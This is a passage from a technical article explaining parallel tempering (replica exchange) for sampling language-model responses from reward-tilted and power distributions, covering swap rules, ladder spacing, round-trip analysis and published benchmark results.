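If i is the colder rung, the program always accepts a swap that gives rung i a response with an equal or higher reward. It accepts a lower-reward response with a probability that falls as the loss of reward or the gap between the tilt strengths grows. With λ_i = 2 and λ_j = 1, the program accepts a swap that lowers the colder rung's reward by two points with probability e⁻², about 0.14. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, derive the same rule for image generators, where the chains run on the random noise that the model turns into a picture. They describe its effect as sorting by reward across the ladder. The sorting has to be imperfect, because rejecting every swap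 that lowers the colder rung's reward would give high-reward responses too much probability there.

A swap needs no new text and no new call to the model or the reward, since the program already has both scores. The swap rule also has no length factor, unlike the rule for rewriting an ending after a uniform cut. The stored scores suffice only if r is a fixed function of the response, so a judge that can give the same text different scores would need separate treatment.

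For the power distribution, r(x) = log p(x) and λ = α − 1. The exponent becomes (α_i − α_j)(log p(x_j) − log p(x_i)), which gives the swap rule that Theodoropoulos and colleagues use. Generation already supplies the log-probabilities. In their test of four replicas of an 8-billion-parameter model on coding problems, swaps took 0.037 seconds per problem and local steps took 37.2 seconds. This was only slightly longer than the 36.1 seconds of local steps for a single chain, because the hardware could process the four replicas in one batch. The extra replicas still generate extra tokens, and the peak memory for the model's stored intermediate results rose from 0.86 to 3.21 gibibytes. On a 9-billion-parameter model, three replicas took 1.72 times as long as one.

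The cancellation of Z gives parallel tempering an advantage over simulated tempering, an older, related method that runs one chain and varies its temperature. Moving a single response x from λ_i to λ_j changes its unnormalised weight by the factor exp((λ_j − λ_i) r(x)), but to spend equal time at every rung, the program must also estimate Z_i/Z_j and multiply by it. Hukushima and Nemoto point out that parallel tempering avoids this estimate, and that poor estimates can easily stop the single chain from moving between temperatures.

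### Five responses in a line

Suppose there are only five responses, arranged in a line, and the base model gives each probability 1/5. Responses 1 and 5 have reward 6, and the three between them have reward 0. A local step proposes the left or the right neighbour with probability 1/2 each and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If the proposal would step off the end, the chain stays where it is.

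Write w = exp(6λ) for the weight of an end relative to a middle response. The chain leaves response 1 with probability 1/(2w) per step, so it needs 2w steps on average to reach response 2. From a middle response k, it goes right half the time. The other half of the time it goes left and must first get back to k. If t_k is the expected number of steps from k to k + 1, then

t_k = 1 + (t_{k−1} + t_k)/2, which gives t_k = t_{k−1} + 2.

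The four expected times are 2w, 2w + 2, 2w + 4 and 2w + 6. They add up to 8w + 12, which is the expected time to cross from one end to the other.

| Tilt strength λ | Probability of each end | Probability of each middle response | Expected steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 20 |
| 1/6 | 0.322 | 0.119 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.0012 | 3,239 |

At λ = 1, the chain needs about 3,200 steps to cross from one end to the other, and it spends almost all of them stuck at an end. At λ = 1/6, it needs only about 34 steps, but samples from that rung would be wrong as output because more than a third of them are middle responses.

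Both rungs now run together, starting at response 1. In each round, each rung takes one local step, and then the program proposes one swap. The cold rung stays at response 1 for many rounds while the hot rung moves among the responses. When the hot rung holds response 3, a swap would give the cold rung a response with reward 0, and the program accepts it with probability exp((1 − 1/6)(0 − 6)) = e⁻⁵, about 0.0067. Under the joint target, the pair "cold at 1, hot at 3" has probability 0.498 × 0.119, or about 0.059, and the exchanged pair has probability 0.0012 × 0.322, or about 0.0004. The ratio of the second probability to the first equals the acceptance probability, up to rounding.

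When the hot rung reaches response 5, the two rewards are equal, so the exponent is zero and the program always accepts the swap. The cold rung then moves from one end to the other without holding a middle response. This first happens after about 34 rounds, or 68 local steps counting both rungs. A single chain at λ = 1 has about a 2 per cent chance of crossing within 68 steps.

The swaps also correct the proportions when the responses at the two ends have different rewards. Suppose response 5 has reward 4 instead of 6. The cold target then gives it e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, of the probability of response 1. The hot target gives it 72 per cent of the probability of response 1, which is too much for the cold rung. But the program accepts only 19 per cent of the proposed swaps that would replace response 1 with response 5 at the cold rung, and accepts all those that would do the reverse. Multiplying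 72 per cent by 19 per cent gives the required 13.5 per cent.

An accepted swap changes nothing when the two rungs hold the same response. With rewards of 6 at both ends, the program accepts about 65 per cent of proposed swaps in the long run, and about half of the accepted swaps are between identical responses.

A ladder with rungs at λ = 1 and λ = 0 would be faster still in this example. The hot rung would draw a fresh response from the base model each round. The base model gives each end a fifth of its probability, so the hot rung would hit the opposite end one time in five, and the cold rung would cross after about five rounds. In general, a swap between the cold rung and the base model proposes replacing the cold response x with a fresh draw y, and is accepted with probability min(1, exp(λ(r(y) − r(x)))). This is the same as a single chain proposing a complete rewrite, and it fails for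 the same reason when the base model rarely produces good responses. Parallel tempering adds intermediate rungs, which help if responses of middling reward lead towards the better ones.

### Weakening only the reward

The ladder above weakens the reward and leaves p(x) unchanged. Syed and colleagues study the general case, where each target is a reference distribution multiplied by a likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1. In statistics, the reference is typically the prior and the full target is the posterior. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the reward-tilted distribution has this form, with the base model as the reference.

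The program can sample exactly from the reference rung, where λ = 0. Hukushima and Nemoto warn that a ladder can fail even when swaps are frequent and every replica visits every temperature. If the highest temperature is too low, a configuration can travel to the top and return to the same region where it was trapped. The reference rung prevents this by replacing the old response with an independent draw, so each round trip brings back a new response. Some ladders don't include this rung. Oh and colleagues use four rungs with the tilt divided by 1, 2, 4 and 8, so even their hottest chain keeps an eighth of the tilt and relies on local moves to get away from its old response.

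Every rung of this ladder also favors fluent text, because each target includes the base model's probability p(x) unscaled. Earl and Deem describe a similar design for biomolecules, in which Fukunishi and colleagues varied the scale of only part of the interaction energy from one replica to the next, such as the attraction between water-repelling groups.

A hard ban gives forbidden responses a factor of 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, so every rung with λ_k > 0 has the same target and the ladder provides no gradual path. The designer can instead give the hot rungs a finite penalty and impose the full ban on the cold rung. In the three-letter model with c banned, a penalty of λ for each c means that a given letter is c with probability e^(−λ)/(2 + e^(−λ)). This falls from 1/3 at λ = 0 to about 0.16 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 3.

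Such a ladder mixes two forms of target, which the general swap rule permits. If f_k(x) is the logarithm of rung k's unnormalised target, the ratio for a swap between rungs i and j is exp(f_i(x_j) + f_j(x_i) − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j)). In *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*, Jung, Marra and Kuželka (2026) replace temperature with noise. Their models generate structures such as small molecules, and their hot rungs target versions of the data with more random corruption. They made this change because the model's energy scale drifted during training, so temperatures that worked early on soon stopped working.

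### Changing the power on the base model

In physics, each rung of the usual ladder raises the entire target distribution to a power b between 0 and 1. For a reward-tilted distribution, each rung is then proportional to p(x)^b exp(bλ r(x)). Lowering b weakens the reward's influence, but it also weakens the base model's preference for plausible text. At b = 0 every string of tokens is equally likely, and almost all of them are gibberish.

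Responses start to lose fluency when the power is only slightly below one. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and at every position the model independently gives one sensible token probability 0.9, while the other 49,999 share the remaining 0.1 equally. For responses of a fixed length, raising the whole response's probability to a power is then the same as raising each token's probability to that power and rescaling. The probability of the sensible token falls from 0.90 to 0.71 at b = 0.9, to 0.40 at b = 0.8 and to about 0.01 at b = 0.5. It falls this far because lowering the power makes each implausible token more likely relative to the sensible one, and there are tens of thousands of implausible tokens. A hot rung at b = 0.5 would move freely between responses, but almost every response it produced would be useless to the colder rungs.

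Theodoropoulos and colleagues avoid this region by keeping every power at 1 or above. Their cold rung has the largest power and supplies the output, and the lowest allowed power, α = 1, gives the base model. For a power distribution, lowering the power toward 1 is therefore the same as weakening the reward log p(x), so the two ladders coincide when α ≥ 1. They differ when the target has an external reward. In that case, weakening only the reward keeps responses on the hot rungs fluent.

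### Changing the length of the text

He et al. build a ladder out of unfinished responses. Rung m holds a text of m chunks, and its target is the tilted distribution for texts of that length. The top rung holds complete responses and supplies the output. The method requires a reward for unfinished text as well as finished text.

A swap between rungs m − 1 and m can't simply exchange the two texts, because they have different lengths. Let x be the shorter text and y the longer one. The program cuts the last chunk, b, from y, which leaves y⁻. It then has a proposal model q write a new chunk, a, after x, which gives x⁺. If the program accepts, y⁻ goes to rung m − 1 and x⁺ to rung m. With the tilt strength written out, the acceptance ratio is

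exp(λ[r(x⁺) − r(x)] − λ[r(y) − r(y⁻)]) × [p(a | x) q(b | y⁻)] / [q(a | x) p(b | y⁻)].

The exponent compares the reward the new chunk adds with the reward the old chunk added. The remaining factor corrects for any difference between the proposal model and the base model. If the base model generates the new chunk, this factor equals 1 and only the rewards matter.

In standard replica exchange, every rung holds the same kind of object and a swap only moves existing responses between rungs. Here each proposed swap requires generating new text and usually evaluating the reward again. The published algorithm has no separate local moves, and all new text comes from the swaps. He and colleagues describe it as a new family of replica-exchange methods, in which the replicas belong to different spaces. They argue that the intermediate lengths act as checkpoints, since the program can judge a new opening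 after one chunk instead of after rewriting the entire response.

How much this helps depends on the reward for unfinished text. If r is zero until the response is complete, all the lower rungs target the base model's distribution over openings. A swap into the top rung then amounts to a complete rewrite by the base model, with acceptance ratio exp(λ(r(x⁺) − r(y))), and the ladder makes good responses no easier to find. He et al. chose a tilt that avoids this problem. They raised the base model's distribution to a power and also favoured chunks in which the model's next-token distributions had low entropy, which can be computed as soon as the chunk is written.

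Changes to the opening also take time to reach the output. The paper's experiments used 16 chunks, so a new first chunk needs 15 accepted swaps to reach a full-length response. Because the pairs alternate, it can rise at most one rung per round, which means this takes at least 15 rounds. The main comparisons used 30 rounds.

The number of rungs can also change during a run. When an accepted chunk ends the response, the program discards all later chunks, and when the last chunk doesn't end the response, the program adds more. The derivation of the swap ratio assumes a fixed ladder, so it doesn't by itself prove that these changes leave the target distribution invariant.

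## How many temperatures are needed, and how should they be spaced?

Parallel tempering needs enough temperatures for neighbouring chains to exchange responses regularly, but each extra temperature requires generating another full chain of text. The right number depends mainly on how widely the reward varies among typical responses at each tilt strength. Where it varies widely, even a small change in tilt changes which responses are typical, so the temperatures must be close together.

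### The distance between two rungs

Suppose rung i is colder than rung j, and each holds an independent draw from its own target. Averaged over these draws, the probability that the program accepts a swap is

Σ min(π_i(x) π_j(y), π_i(y) π_j(x)), with the sum over all pairs x, y.

This sum measures overlap, since it equals one minus the total variation distance between the pair's joint distribution and the same distribution with the two responses exchanged. *Satisfying the fluctuation theorem in free energy calculations with Hamiltonian replica exchange* (2007) makes a similar connection for molecular simulations, where a low average means the two replicas adopt distinct configurations.

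Nobody can compute the sum for a real model, but the spread of the reward gives an approximation. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of the reward under the target with tilt strength s. The distance between the rungs is

d = ∫ σ(s) ds, from λ_j to λ_i.

For a small gap δ = λ_i − λ_j, d is about δσ, where σ² is the variance of the reward at each rung. The logarithm of the swap ratio is G = δ(r(x_j) − r(x_i)). The mean reward rises with the tilt at the rate σ², so it is about δσ² higher at the colder rung i, and the mean of G is about −δ²σ² = −d². The two rewards are independent, so the variance of G is about 2δ²σ² = 2d².

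Now treat G as Gaussian, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. G is positive with probability Φ(−d/√2), and the program accepts all of those swaps. It accepts the others with probability e^G, and they contribute the same amount again. So

average swap acceptance ≈ 2Φ(−d/√2).

Theodoropoulos and colleagues derive this formula for power distributions and take the Gaussian step from David Kofke's 2002 paper *On the Acceptance Probability of Replica-Exchange Monte Carlo Trials*.

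Suppose the reward's standard deviation is 2 at every rung and λ runs from 0 to 5, so the ladder has total length 10. The standard deviation is constant in λ exactly when the reward is Gaussian under the base model. The mean reward then rises by 20 points from the hot end to the cold end, and a draw from the base model has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of reaching the cold rung's mean. A ladder with only the two end rungs would accept one swap in 650 billion. Six evenly spaced rungs, a distance 2 apart, accept about 16 per cent of swaps, and eleven rungs, a distance 1 apart, accept about 48 per cent. On a finite set of responses, the standard deviation can't stay constant as λ keeps increasing, because it falls to zero as the tilt concentrates on the best responses.

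### How long a round trip takes

More rungs make each swap more likely to be accepted, but a response then needs more swaps to cross the ladder. The expected length of a round trip depends on both effects. Suppose every pair has the same acceptance probability a. Then the expected number of rejections in crossing the ladder once is R = (K − 1)(1 − a)/a.

In the sequential schedule, each sweep attempts swaps between pairs in order from the hot end. A response can travel from the hot end to the cold rung in one sweep, but it moves back at most one rung per sweep, so a round trip without rejections takes K sweeps. Theodoropoulos and colleagues show that rejections raise the expected number of sweeps to K(1 + R). The alternating schedule, which attempts swaps for the odd and even pairs in turn, takes 2K(1 + R) rounds on average.

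A third schedule uses a coin toss each round to choose between the odd and even pairs. A response then moves up and down at random, and the expected round-trip time becomes 2K(K − 1 + R). Under strict alternation, a response keeps moving in the same direction until a swap fails or it reaches an end. Syed and colleagues call the alternating schedule non-reversible for this reason, and they prove that it completes round trips at a higher rate than the random one on any ladder with more than two rungs.

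These are the expected times for the ladder of length 10:

| Rungs | Swaps accepted | Sequential (sweeps) | Alternating (rounds) | Random (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 167 | 333 | 381 |
| 7 | 24% | 141 | 282 | 352 |
| 11 | 48% | 130 | 261 | 459 |
| 21 | 72% | 181 | 363 | 1,161 |
| 101 | 94% | 704 | 1,409 | 21,407 |

Each entry is the time one replica takes to complete a round trip. K replicas travel at once and each round updates K chains, so the factors of K cancel and the entry also equals the average number of single-chain updates per completed round trip. Under the first two schedules, eleven rungs need fewer updates per round trip than six. The minimum is at nine or ten rungs, and anything from eight to twelve needs nearly as few.

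Under the random schedule, the ladder that needs the least computation has seven temperatures and accepts 24 per cent of swaps. This is close to an older rule of 23 per cent, which Katzgraber, Trebst and colleagues attribute to Kone and Kofke and dispute in *Feedback-optimized parallel tempering Monte Carlo*. The rule doesn't carry over to the alternating schedule, where a higher acceptance rate is worth the extra computation.

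The sequential schedule needs half as many iterations as the alternating one, but it must run its swaps one after another. It is still faster unless this makes each iteration take more than twice as long as an alternating one. With a few replicas of a language model, swaps take only about a thousandth of the running time, so Theodoropoulos and colleagues use the sequential schedule.

All three formulas assume that each swap attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever happened before. Syed and colleagues derive this by assuming that every chain has already reached its target and that the local steps between swaps make the new reward independent of the old one. Chains that rewrite endings can easily violate the second assumption. If a swap lowers the colder rung's reward and the program then rejects every local proposal at both rungs, the next attempt on that pair is certain to undo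 the swap, because doing so raises the colder rung's reward. In Syed and colleagues' tests on statistical and physical models, more local steps or more rungs brought the observed round-trip rate closer to the formula.

### The communication barrier

As the ladder gets finer, the sum of the rejection probabilities of its pairs settles at a fixed value. In the example it is 4.2 with six rungs, 5.2 with eleven and 5.6 with 101. Syed and colleagues call the limit the global communication barrier, Λ, and prove that

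Λ = ½ ∫ E|r(X) − r(X′)| ds, from s = 0 to λ,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the target with tilt s. For Gaussian rewards this is the ladder's total length divided by √π, or 5.64 in the example.

With the alternating schedule and unlimited rungs, the whole ladder completes one round trip every 2 + 2Λ rounds, or about 13 here. With eleven rungs, it completes one every 24 rounds. Under the random schedule, the rate falls towards zero as rungs are added. Syed and colleagues recommend about 2Λ + 1 rungs, which is twelve in the example. With that many, the program rejects about half of the swaps. They advise using any further processors to run separate copies of the ladder.

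Their estimates of the barrier range from 0.4 for a small discrete distribution to 88 for a model of how breast cancer cells evolved, which they ran with 300 chains. Under simplifying assumptions, the barrier grows with the square root of the dimension. For text, it should grow with the square root of the response length when the reward is a sum of many roughly independent contributions along the response, as log p(x) may be. A response four times as long would then need about twice as many rungs. Under similar assumptions, the barrier hardly depends on the number of modes, so a small barrier is not evidence that the target has only one mode.

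### Equal acceptance and geometric spacing

For a fixed number of rungs, the sum of the rejection probabilities is nearly fixed, and spacing only changes how it is divided among the pairs. A pair with acceptance probability a adds a penalty of (1 − a)/a, which rises steeply as a approaches zero, so one bad pair increases the total penalty by more than several good pairs reduce it. The total is smallest when all pairs have the same acceptance probability. Theodoropoulos and colleagues reach the same ladder by instead making the worst pair as good as possible. Under both criteria, neighbouring rungs are the same distance d apart.

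If σ is constant, equal distances mean equal steps in λ. For a power distribution, σ is the standard deviation of log p(x) and may be proportional to 1/α. Equal distances then mean a constant ratio between neighbouring powers, or a geometric ladder. Predescu, Predescu and Ciobanu argue in *The incomplete beta function law for parallel tempering sampling* that a geometric progression is the best first guess for physical systems.

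The spacing can matter a good deal. With σ = 5/α and five rungs from α = 1 to α = 4, the geometric ladder is 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83, 4, and each adjacent pair accepts about 22 per cent of swaps. Even steps of 0.75 give acceptances of 5, 21, 35 and 46 per cent, with the bottleneck next to the base model. A sequential round trip takes 76 sweeps on the geometric ladder and 139 on the evenly spaced one. For an external reward, a geometric ladder in λ can't include λ = 0, so the designer has to add the base-model rung separately.

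Published language model ladders have fewer rungs than these calculations give. Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran four replicas at α = 2.35, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 on 500 competition mathematics problems, and with an 8-billion-parameter model 20 per cent of swaps were accepted. Solving the acceptance formula for d gives a distance of about 1.8 between neighbouring replicas, so the standard deviation of log p(x) is about 10. If this standard deviation falls as 1/α, the distance from the base model to α = 2.9 is about 28, and covering it at the same acceptance rate would take about 16 rungs. This estimate is rough because the 20 per cent figure is an average over many problems and includes swaps made before the chains had settled.

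A response that reaches the hot end of the published ladder is therefore still in a strongly tilted chain and isn't replaced by a fresh draw. At 20 per cent acceptance, a round trip across four rungs takes about 52 sweeps, but a full-length run on these problems has only 20. Few replicas can therefore have completed a round trip. The swaps may still improve the answers, but that has to be tested by experiment.

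### Tuning the ladder

The designer seldom knows σ in advance, but can measure the rejection rates directly in a short pilot run. Syed and colleagues add these rates up along the ladder and move the rungs so that each adjacent pair has an equal share of the total. Suppose a pilot run with rungs at λ = 0, 1, 3 and 5 gives rejection rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The running totals are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2, so each of the three pairs should get 0.4. With straight-line interpolation, the total reaches 0.4 when λ is about 1.67 and 0.8 when λ is 3, so the new ladder is 0, 1.67, 3 and 5. Syed and colleagues use a smooth curve instead of straight lines, and repeat the adjustment with runs that double in length. Acceptance rates were nearly equal within ten rounds on all 16 of their test models.

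On a language model, σ can differ from prompt to prompt. Theodoropoulos and colleagues used one ladder for each benchmark, but the average acceptance rate over a benchmark can be high even if swaps almost never succeed on some prompts. Tuning the ladder separately for each prompt would fix this, but it would require generating more text.

Changing the ladder during the run that supplies the output can bias that output. A round leaves the joint target invariant for any fixed ladder, but not necessarily when the choice of ladder depends on the chain's own states. For example, suppose a target gives responses A and B probability 1/2 each, and two samplers both have this target. The fast sampler switches responses with probability 1/2 per step, and the slow one with probability 1/10. A program that uses the fast sampler at A and the slow one at B spends five-sixths of its time at B instead of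 half.

Zhao and Pillai (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Optimal Parallel Tempering MCMC*, cite two conditions that together restore convergence. The changes to the transition rule must shrink to zero, and the time the current rule needs to approach its target must stay bounded in probability. Their own method adjusts the temperatures throughout the run and damps the adjustments to meet the first condition. Both conditions concern the limit of a long run, so they give little information about the error after twenty sweeps. It is simpler to tune the temperatures first, then fix them and discard the tuning samples, as Syed and colleagues do with the first half of each run. With the temperatures fixed, every later round leaves the joint target invariant.

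### When typical text changes abruptly

The reward's standard deviation can peak sharply as λ varies. Suppose the base model writes a special kind of response, with reward 20, with total probability e⁻⁴⁵, and all other responses have reward 0. At tilt λ, the odds of the special kind are e^(20λ − 45), so its share of responses rises from 0.7 per cent at λ = 2 to 99.3 per cent at λ = 2.5. The standard deviation reaches 10 at λ = 2.25.

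A ladder with adjacent rungs at 2 and 2.5 accepts only 1.3 per cent of attempted swaps between them. Adding a rung at 2.25 raises acceptance to 51 per cent for both new pairs, but nearly all of those swaps exchange two responses of the same kind. Only 0.7 per cent of attempts exchange an ordinary response for a special one, compared with 27 per cent when there are rungs at 2.25 and 2.3. The ladder therefore needs several closely spaced rungs around the change from ordinary to special responses, even though the acceptance rate looks adequate with only one.

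Katzgraber and colleagues found such a bottleneck in a simple model of a magnet, which loses its magnetic order at a critical temperature. On a geometric ladder of 21 temperatures, swap acceptance dipped sharply near that point. A ladder with about 40 per cent acceptance everywhere still had a bottleneck there. To fix this, they label each replica with the end of the ladder it visited last and record the proportion of replicas with each label at every temperature. These proportions change abruptly across a bottleneck, so they move the temperatures closer to it.

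After three or four such adjustments, the ladder's acceptance rates were highest near the critical temperature. This conflicts with the equal-acceptance rule, probably because that rule assumes that acceptances don't depend on history, but replicas change slowly near a transition.

It isn't clear where such peaks occur for language models. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports abrupt changes at token temperatures near 0.02 and 0.5. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) finds no apparent critical point in an artificial language with a fixed tree structure. Both concern the temperature applied to individual tokens, which *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) distinguishes from a temperature applied to whole states.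 A designer therefore can't use these results to place the rungs in a ladder of reward tilts, but can use a pilot run that records the reward's variance at several tilts.

### Paths other than a straight line

So far, every rung has been on a straight line between the logarithms of the base model and the target. Syed, Romaniello and colleagues (2021) show in *Parallel tempering on optimized paths* that this path can be far from the best. For two Gaussian distributions with equal spread whose means are z standard deviations apart, the best possible round-trip rate on the straight path falls as 1/z. If the path instead widens the distributions in the middle, so that neighbours overlap more, the rate falls no faster than 1/log z. In practice, they build the path from several straight pieces and adjust the joints using samples from the run.

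The example of length 10 has this form, with z = 10 for the reward. Widening the middle rungs by lowering the power on p(x) would bring back the gibberish that the reward-only ladder avoids. A designer could instead give them targets of the form p(x) exp(g(r(x))), where g spreads the reward more widely. The factor p(x) still cancels in the swap rule, and the cold rung keeps its original target. The wider rungs would also hold more low-reward responses, so their local moves would need to be able to improve those responses.

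### What the replicas cost

Extra replicas add computation mainly through the text they generate. If each update cuts a 1,000-token response at the middle on average, it generates 500 new tokens, so a round trip on the eleven-rung ladder takes about 65,000 tokens. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report totals of 83,000 to 349,000 tokens per problem, including rejected proposals, on four benchmarks with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

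Batching keeps the running time down only until the hardware is saturated, after which K replicas take about K times as long as one. The memory for each replica's stored intermediate results grows with the length of its response. For a 9-billion-parameter model, going from one replica to three raised the peak from 3.06 to 7.56 gibibytes. When the reward comes from a separate model, every new response also needs a call to that model.

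The text from the other rungs can also be used. Dorman and colleagues estimate averages under the base model by combining samples from several tilt strengths, weighting each response according to how likely it is under the whole mixture of tilts. The same calculation estimates the normalising constant at every rung. These estimates rely on the chains having sampled their targets, so any error in that sampling carries over into the estimates.

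## What have experiments with tempering found?

In published experiments, parallel tempering has usually beaten a single Markov chain by a few percentage points on mathematics, science and coding questions. Nearly all of these experiments measured task scores, such as the share of correct answers, rather than how close the samples came to the target distribution. Better sampling can raise a score, but so can sampling errors that happen to favour correct answers.

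### Parallel Power Tempering against one long chain

Theodoropoulos and colleagues call their method Parallel Power Tempering. It targets the power distribution and returns the response at the coldest rung. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks included:

- MATH500, the 500 competition mathematics problems mentioned earlier
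- GPQA, from which they took 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions
- AIME, an American mathematics contest, from which they took 60 problems
- LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming contests.

The power at the cold rung was 2.9 on MATH500, 2.4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and 1.5 on GPQA. The target distribution therefore varies by benchmark, and accuracy depends on both how well the power suits the questions and how well the program samples from that distribution.

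On MATH500, Qwen3-8B answered 83.9 per cent of problems correctly with ordinary sampling, 82.2 per cent with Karan and Du's sampler and 88.0 per cent with tempering. A single chain with the truncation fault repaired scored 85.3 per cent, so the repair accounts for about 3.1 points of tempering's 5.8-point gain over Karan and Du's sampler. The extra replicas and their swaps account for the other 2.7. On Qwen3-4B, the repair added 1.0 points and the replicas and swaps added 1.5.

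Extra replicas also generate extra text, so a fair test must give the single chain as many tokens. Theodoropoulos and colleagues did this by running the single chain for more local steps. On Qwen3-8B, tempering scored 88.0 per cent against the single chain's 85.6 on MATH500, 60.1 against 59.1 on GPQA, 78.3 against 75.3 on AIME and 58.4 against 54.9 on LiveCodeBench. The single chain used more tokens on all four benchmarks. On MATH500, it used 131,000 per problem, against 89,000 for tempering. On Qwen3-4B, tempering led by 0.6 to 5.6 points.

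Some of these differences are small given the number of questions. Three points on AIME is fewer than two problems out of 60. Across five runs with Qwen3-8B, tempering's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points on AIME and 0.6 on MATH500. If the long chain varied as much, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors on AIME and about six on MATH500. These standard errors account for only the randomness of the samplers and leave out the choice of problems. Still, all eight comparisons favour tempering, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

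Results on other models varied more. On AIME, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 82.3 per cent with ordinary sampling to 93.3 per cent with three replicas at powers of only 1.25, 1.4 and 1.6. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5 scored 9.3 per cent with tempering but 15.1 per cent with a lower token temperature. The acceptance rate for swaps did not predict whether tempering would raise accuracy. The program accepted 51 per cent of swaps when tempering failed with Qwen2.5 and about 19 per cent when it helped Qwen3-8B on AIME.

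### The same ladder without swaps

To isolate the effect of the swaps, Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran the ladder without them, keeping the number of replicas, their powers, the maximum length and the local steps the same.

In the main comparison, the version with swaps outputs the response at the coldest rung, while the version without swaps outputs whichever replica's response has the highest probability under the base model. Responses chosen the second way don't follow the target distribution of any rung. An appendix also gives the accuracy of the coldest rung without swaps, which allows a cleaner comparison.

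The table combines these results for Qwen3-8B with several other tests from the same work. The first six rows give scores for a single response, and the last two give scores for a majority vote over final answers.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 85.6 | 59.1 | 75.3 |
| Ladder without swaps, coldest rung | 84.9 | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Ladder without swaps, most probable response | 86.0 | 57.6 | 76.7 |
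| Ladder with alternating swaps, coldest rung | 85.9 | 57.1 | 75.7 |
| Ladder with sequential swaps, coldest rung | 88.0 | 60.1 | 78.3 |
| Independent samples, most probable response | 84.6 | 56.5 | 72.8 |
| Independent samples, majority vote | 90.3 | 60.1 | 78.6 |
| Ladder with sequential swaps, majority vote | 90.0 | 61.6 | 81.7 |

Sequential swaps improve on the ladder without swaps by 1.6 to 3.1 points under either output rule. On Qwen3-4B, the gains range from 0.7 to 4.0 points.

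The advantage of swapping almost disappears with the alternating schedule. Its accuracy is one point higher than the coldest rung's without swaps on MATH500, and slightly lower on GPQA and AIME. This is probably because the runs are very short and the alternating schedule attempts only half as many swaps per round.

These comparisons also suggest that at least one version hadn't converged when it stopped. The coldest rung has the same target with or without swaps, so both versions would reach the same accuracy if they ran for long enough. On MATH500 their accuracies differ by 3.1 points. For any one problem, two samplers' chances of a correct answer differ by at most the sum of their total variation distances from the target. If the measured gap isn't due to chance, those two distances, averaged over the problems, must add up to at least 0.031. At least one version was then more than 0.015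 from its target on average, and possibly much further. We can't tell from this bound which version was closer, because nobody knows the accuracy of exact samples from the power distribution.

Majority voting over independent samples from the base model is also a simpler option for someone who only wants correct answers. With the same number of tokens, it scored higher than a single tempered response on MATH500 and AIME, and the same on GPQA. A vote among the tempered replicas did better still on GPQA and AIME. But voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for open-ended text. It also favours the most common answer, so it doesn't produce samples from the power distribution.

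### Replicas, spacing and local steps

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also varied the number of replicas from one to five while keeping the range of powers fixed. Accuracy improved with more replicas, but each added replica meant generating more text, so the improvement could have come from the finer ladder, the extra computation, or both.

They then fixed the number of replicas at five and compared four ways of spacing the powers, on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Even spacing brought limited gains. Random spacing did little on MATH500 and lowered accuracy on HumanEval. Geometric spacing improved both, and spacing the powers for equal swap acceptance worked best. The theory of ladder design would suggest this order, although it assumes that every chain has already reached its target.

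Accuracy also rose with the number of local steps per block. Compared with one step, four steps raised accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 4.1 on HumanEval, and ten steps raised it by 4.4 and 6.6. Since accuracy still changed between four and ten steps, the output distribution must have changed too.

On real prompts, Theodoropoulos and colleagues checked the distribution only indirectly, by comparing how probable the responses were. On MATH500, tempered responses from Qwen3-8B had higher average log-probabilities per token than responses from the other methods, and fewer of them were very improbable. This is the expected direction for a power distribution. But nobody knows the average log-probability of the exact target, so the sampler could have overshot it or fallen short. They measured the distance to the target only in their two-token example.

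### Replica exchange over unfinished responses

He and colleagues tested their method, whose rungs hold texts of different lengths, on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics-specialised version. They targeted the power distribution with α = 4, with or without the additional tilt towards low-entropy chunks.

He et al. mainly compared replica exchange with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many responses at once, one chunk at a time, and after each chunk copies the promising ones and drops others. They ran sequential Monte Carlo with 15 responses and replica exchange for 30 rounds, which took about the same amount of computation. Without the entropy tilt, replica exchange scored 74.6 per cent on the mathematics model and sequential Monte Carlo scored 77.0. A low token temperature alone scored 68.5. On the general model, the three scores were 67.9, 70.2 and 63.3.

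The entropy tilt narrowed the gap between the two samplers. With the best of three tilt strengths for each, replica exchange reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on the mathematics model and sequential Monte Carlo reached 77.7. These figures are slightly inflated because the best strength was chosen on the same problems used to measure accuracy. The strongest tilt didn't always work best. He et al. suggest that a strong tilt makes the target too different from the distribution that proposes new text, so the program accepts fewer swaps.

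Both methods improved faster with extra computation than Karan and Du's single chain did. He et al. attribute this to the checkpoints that the shorter texts provide, which the single chain lacks.

The strongest simple competitor was best-of-N, which draws N independent responses and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. It outperformed replica exchange and roughly matched sequential Monte Carlo, even though it is not designed to sample from the power distribution. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a method samples from that distribution, since a perfect sampler could still score below best-of-N.

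The GPQA scores are too close to rank the methods clearly. He et al. tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two samplers, four powers and two tilt strengths. All 16 scores are between 45.8 and 51.2 per cent, and the standard error for a single score on 198 questions is about 3.6 points.

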